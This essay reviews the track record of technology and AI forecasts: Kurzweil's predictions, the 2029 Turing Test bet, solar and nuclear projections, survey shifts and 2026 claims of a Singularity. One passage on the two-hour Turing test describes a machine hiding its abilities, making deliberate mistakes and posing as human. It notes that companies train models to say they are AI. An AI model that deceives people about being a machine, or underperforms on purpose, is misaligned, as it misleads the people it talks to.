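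Kurzweil's software predictions have held up better. In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also predicted a worldwide network connecting people to each other and to libraries, though Rennie points out that the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. He expected spoken translation by phone to be common by 2009, but it had only just arrived in a few apps by then and became common in the following decade. One of Armstrong's readers, who reviewed the predictions for 2019 in 2020, was impressed that Kurzweil had foreseen the wide use of neural networks, since the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect it.

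His predictions are weakest in medicine. He predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease, and rated this correct because the American cancer death rate fell by 11 per cent between 1999 and 2007. But he attributed much of the fall to better imaging, and said the new genetic medicines had come too late to affect these figures.

Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy failed by a wide margin. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu notes that Kurzweil assumed it was already rising by almost half a year annually, when the actual American figure was about 0.2 years. Life expectancy in the United States was about 77 years in 2001 and 79 in 2024. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date from 2011 to 2029.

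Many of his successful social predictions were that something would stay the same. The two predictions for 2019 that the volunteers rated highest were that there would still be an underclass, and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. The privacy prediction was a good one to make in 1999, when few people carried phones that recorded where they went. He also expected the American economy to grow without interruption until 2019, but it shrank sharply in the recession of 2008–09.

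Kurzweil's wrong predictions were usually too early, whereas someone extrapolating in a straight line would predict changes too late. His curves for computing power were roughly right until 2009, but he could not use them to predict how long engineers would take to turn that power into products, or whether people would want to wear those products.

### The wager on 2029

Kurzweil's best-known open prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing Test by 2029, also has the clearest terms. In 2002 he bet on it against Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, on a website for public long-term predictions. *Bet 1* gives the exact wording, which is Kapor's: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

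In a Turing test, a judge chats by text with a machine and people and tries to tell which is which. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes unusually demanding rules for the test. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two of the humans.

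Short tests are much easier to pass. In 2014 the organisers of a five-minute contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling a third of the judges. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the program, was unimpressed and did not claim the money. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. On the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that even 15 minutes would be too short, and kept his date of 2029.

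The most impressive short test came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, but only 36 per cent of the time without that instruction.

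Participants who noticed no difference between the two would have chosen the machine as the human about half the time, so a score of 73 per cent means that they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. One commenter on *AGI When?*, a page where people bet on a stricter test, had tried the experiment and thought the participants were not very skilled. Judges who had studied the machines beforehand could use the same difference to identify them.

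Two hours of questioning would also test how well a machine can imitate human limits, not just its intelligence. A judge could recognize a language model because it answers questions on medieval law, organic chemistry and Finnish too well, so it would have to hide most of its abilities, make mistakes and type slowly. Companies usually train their models to say that they are AI, so someone may have to build a machine specially for the wager. Whoever asks for an early test has to pay for that test. According to *A wager on the Turing test*, the foundation running the bet does not have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

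Outside forecasters favour Kurzweil to win the bet. In October 2025, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass under the bet's rules. Another Metaculus question, about a long test with well-informed judges, had a median date of May 2029, only months before the deadline.

Kurzweil has also prepared a defence in case he loses. In a film he made about the Singularity, an AI character named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. If that happened, Kurzweil argues, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable defence of the general thesis, but he couldn't also claim credit for the date.

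Winning the bet would not establish everything he predicted for 2029, nor would it vindicate copying the brain, his favoured route to human-level AI. A chat also doesn't test whether a machine can do a person's job. OpenAI's coding agents converse easily, but they still fail at most tasks that take the company's researchers half a day.

### Forecasts that were too low

Official forecasts of solar power are the best evidence that experts can expect linear growth when growth is exponential. In 2010 the International Energy Agency's main scenario projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2024. The world passed that figure around January 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than ten times as much.

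The scenario required about 10 gigawatts of new panels a year, compared with the roughly 7 gigawatts installed worldwide in 2009. Year after year, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed annual installations would stay roughly flat, so total capacity would grow linearly.

The agency's economists could calculate compound growth, so the exponential growth bias that psychologists measure does not explain their error. They described their figures as scenarios based on existing government policies rather than as forecasts, and many of those policies were subsidies due to expire. But panels became cheaper, governments adopted new policies, and the scenarios kept missing in the same direction, which an honest forecaster would eventually have corrected for.

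Forecasts of AI have often been too low as well, though not because the forecasters thought linearly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a test of competition problems. The best model at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent in June 2022 and 52 per cent in 2025. A straight line through 6.9 and 12.7 per cent reaches only about 30 per cent in 2025, so they expected progress to speed up. It sped up much more than they expected, and a Google model scored 50 per cent in June 2022, about three years early.

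The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the relevant fields gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The same participants expected the cost of clean hydrogen to fall faster than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

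In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. In the survey a year later, the date was 2047. Between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2023, the median date on Metaculus for a general AI system moved from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s. These shifts show that recent progress surprised people, but the new dates could still be wrong because forecasters can overreact to a surprise.

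Even within a single survey, some predictions were too late and others too early. In 2016 the median researcher expected a machine to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. The median forecast for a machine folding laundry as quickly as a shop assistant was about 2022, but robots in 2025 still folded clothes more slowly than people.

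### Forecasts that were too high

Researchers in the early decades of AI were far too optimistic. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, predicted that ten people would make significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

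Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases, including the Dartmouth proposal and Kurzweil's 1999 book. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. In chess, for example, a line through the ratings of programs gave a much more accurate date than Simon did, although he knew more about AI than almost anyone at the time.

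Experts have made the same mistake with modern methods. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. Software had become very good at finding particular abnormalities, but radiologists also decide which scans to do, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

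Extrapolating exponential growth has produced errors as large as those in the solar scenarios. In the early 1970s, when nuclear power was growing very quickly, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was about 350. Someone who doubted that exponential growth would continue would have been right about nuclear power in 1974 and wrong about solar power in 2010.

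Kurzweil also overestimated how fast solar power would grow. In 2011 he said that it was doubling every two years and was eight doublings away from meeting all the world's energy needs, which gives a date of 2027. Solar generation then doubled about five times in 13 years, or once every 2.6 years. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy. Kurzweil's error was smaller than the energy agency's, and he was right that growth would be exponential, but his doubling time was too short.

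Luu found this habit throughout Kurzweil's work and called it "rounding up". The forecasters who did best in Luu's comparison knew a subject in detail and severely criticised their own past errors. In memos from the 1990s, for example, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw much of what the Internet would do. But Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

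### Predicting within one's lifetime

People often suspect that forecasters choose dates for the Singularity so that they will live to benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that each of them had predicted the breakthrough for around their own seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, people predict that a favourable technology will arrive at the latest date they could still expect to be alive.

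Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045. He has said that he hopes medicine will keep him alive until then, so he has a personal stake in both his life-expectancy forecast and his Singularity date. The other pioneers' predicted dates match their lifespans less closely. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century and lived until 2009. Vinge died in 2024, aged 79, six years before the end of his predicted range.

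Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*, tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that it did not hold. Many of the predicted dates were long before or long after the predictor's expected death, and only about one in five fell within five years of it.

They found a different pattern: more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when people made them. This could explain why the suspicion seems plausible, since most people who say "in twenty years" will live to see the date, even if they never considered their own lifespan. Twenty years is also convenient because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to check soon.

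### "The Singularity has begun"

In 2026 several technology leaders stopped predicting the Singularity and said it was under way. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected their statements for Fortune. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Altman agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills".

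Musk, as Kahn quotes him, gave no definition that could be tested. Altman gave no threshold either, and the smooth exponential he described doesn't have one. Altman can reasonably say that change is now fast, but not that something began in 2026.

The Collisons called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but their company, Stripe, supplied figures. From January, the number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for setting up an American corporation, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 per cent in a year, the biggest jump in its history. The median business that joined in 2026 earned 50 per cent more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

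These changes are large, and the revenue figure is the most interesting because many half-serious new firms would normally pull the median down. But the data cover only Stripe's customers, and Stripe may be attracting more of the businesses that would have started anyway. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, in which one-person firms rose by 20 per cent from 2025 while the formation of larger firms barely changed. AI tools that do the work of a first employee would produce this result.

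A surge in new companies has happened before without a singularity. Applications to start a business in the United States rose by more than half between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, and then levelled off. Stripe's figures show that starting a company has become much easier, but not that change has become too fast for people to follow. One year of data also can't show whether the growth will continue.

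Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most careful argument in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In the published text (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), he defines the Singularity as the time when AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. He takes this from Vinge but requires only faster progress, not the superhuman intelligence Vinge considered essential. That makes his definition easier to meet and to measure.

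As evidence, he said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and that AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, often supplying the central idea. He added that biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, and that AI was increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment.

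Mathematics comes closest to meeting his definition. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through them. People are literally failing to keep up. But a machine can do mathematics without waiting for experiments, and the proofs become progress only when someone has checked them and put them to use.

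Clark's definition concerns speed, but his evidence for the rest of science consists of achievements. A new drug candidate shows that AI can contribute to biology, but not that biology is moving faster. A tenfold increase in code also doesn't imply an equal increase in progress. METR later reported a speed-up at Anthropic, but it applied only to AI research. Clark said there was convincing evidence that the Singularity had begun, but he expected the general acceleration he described "in the coming years".

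Quiggin concluded the opposite in the same month, writing that the Singularity "has been postponed". Clark's best evidence doesn't settle their disagreement, because it comes from coding and mathematics, fields that Quiggin also expects AI to transform. Medicine would be a better test because its clinical trials are slow, and regulators publish how many new drugs they approve each year.
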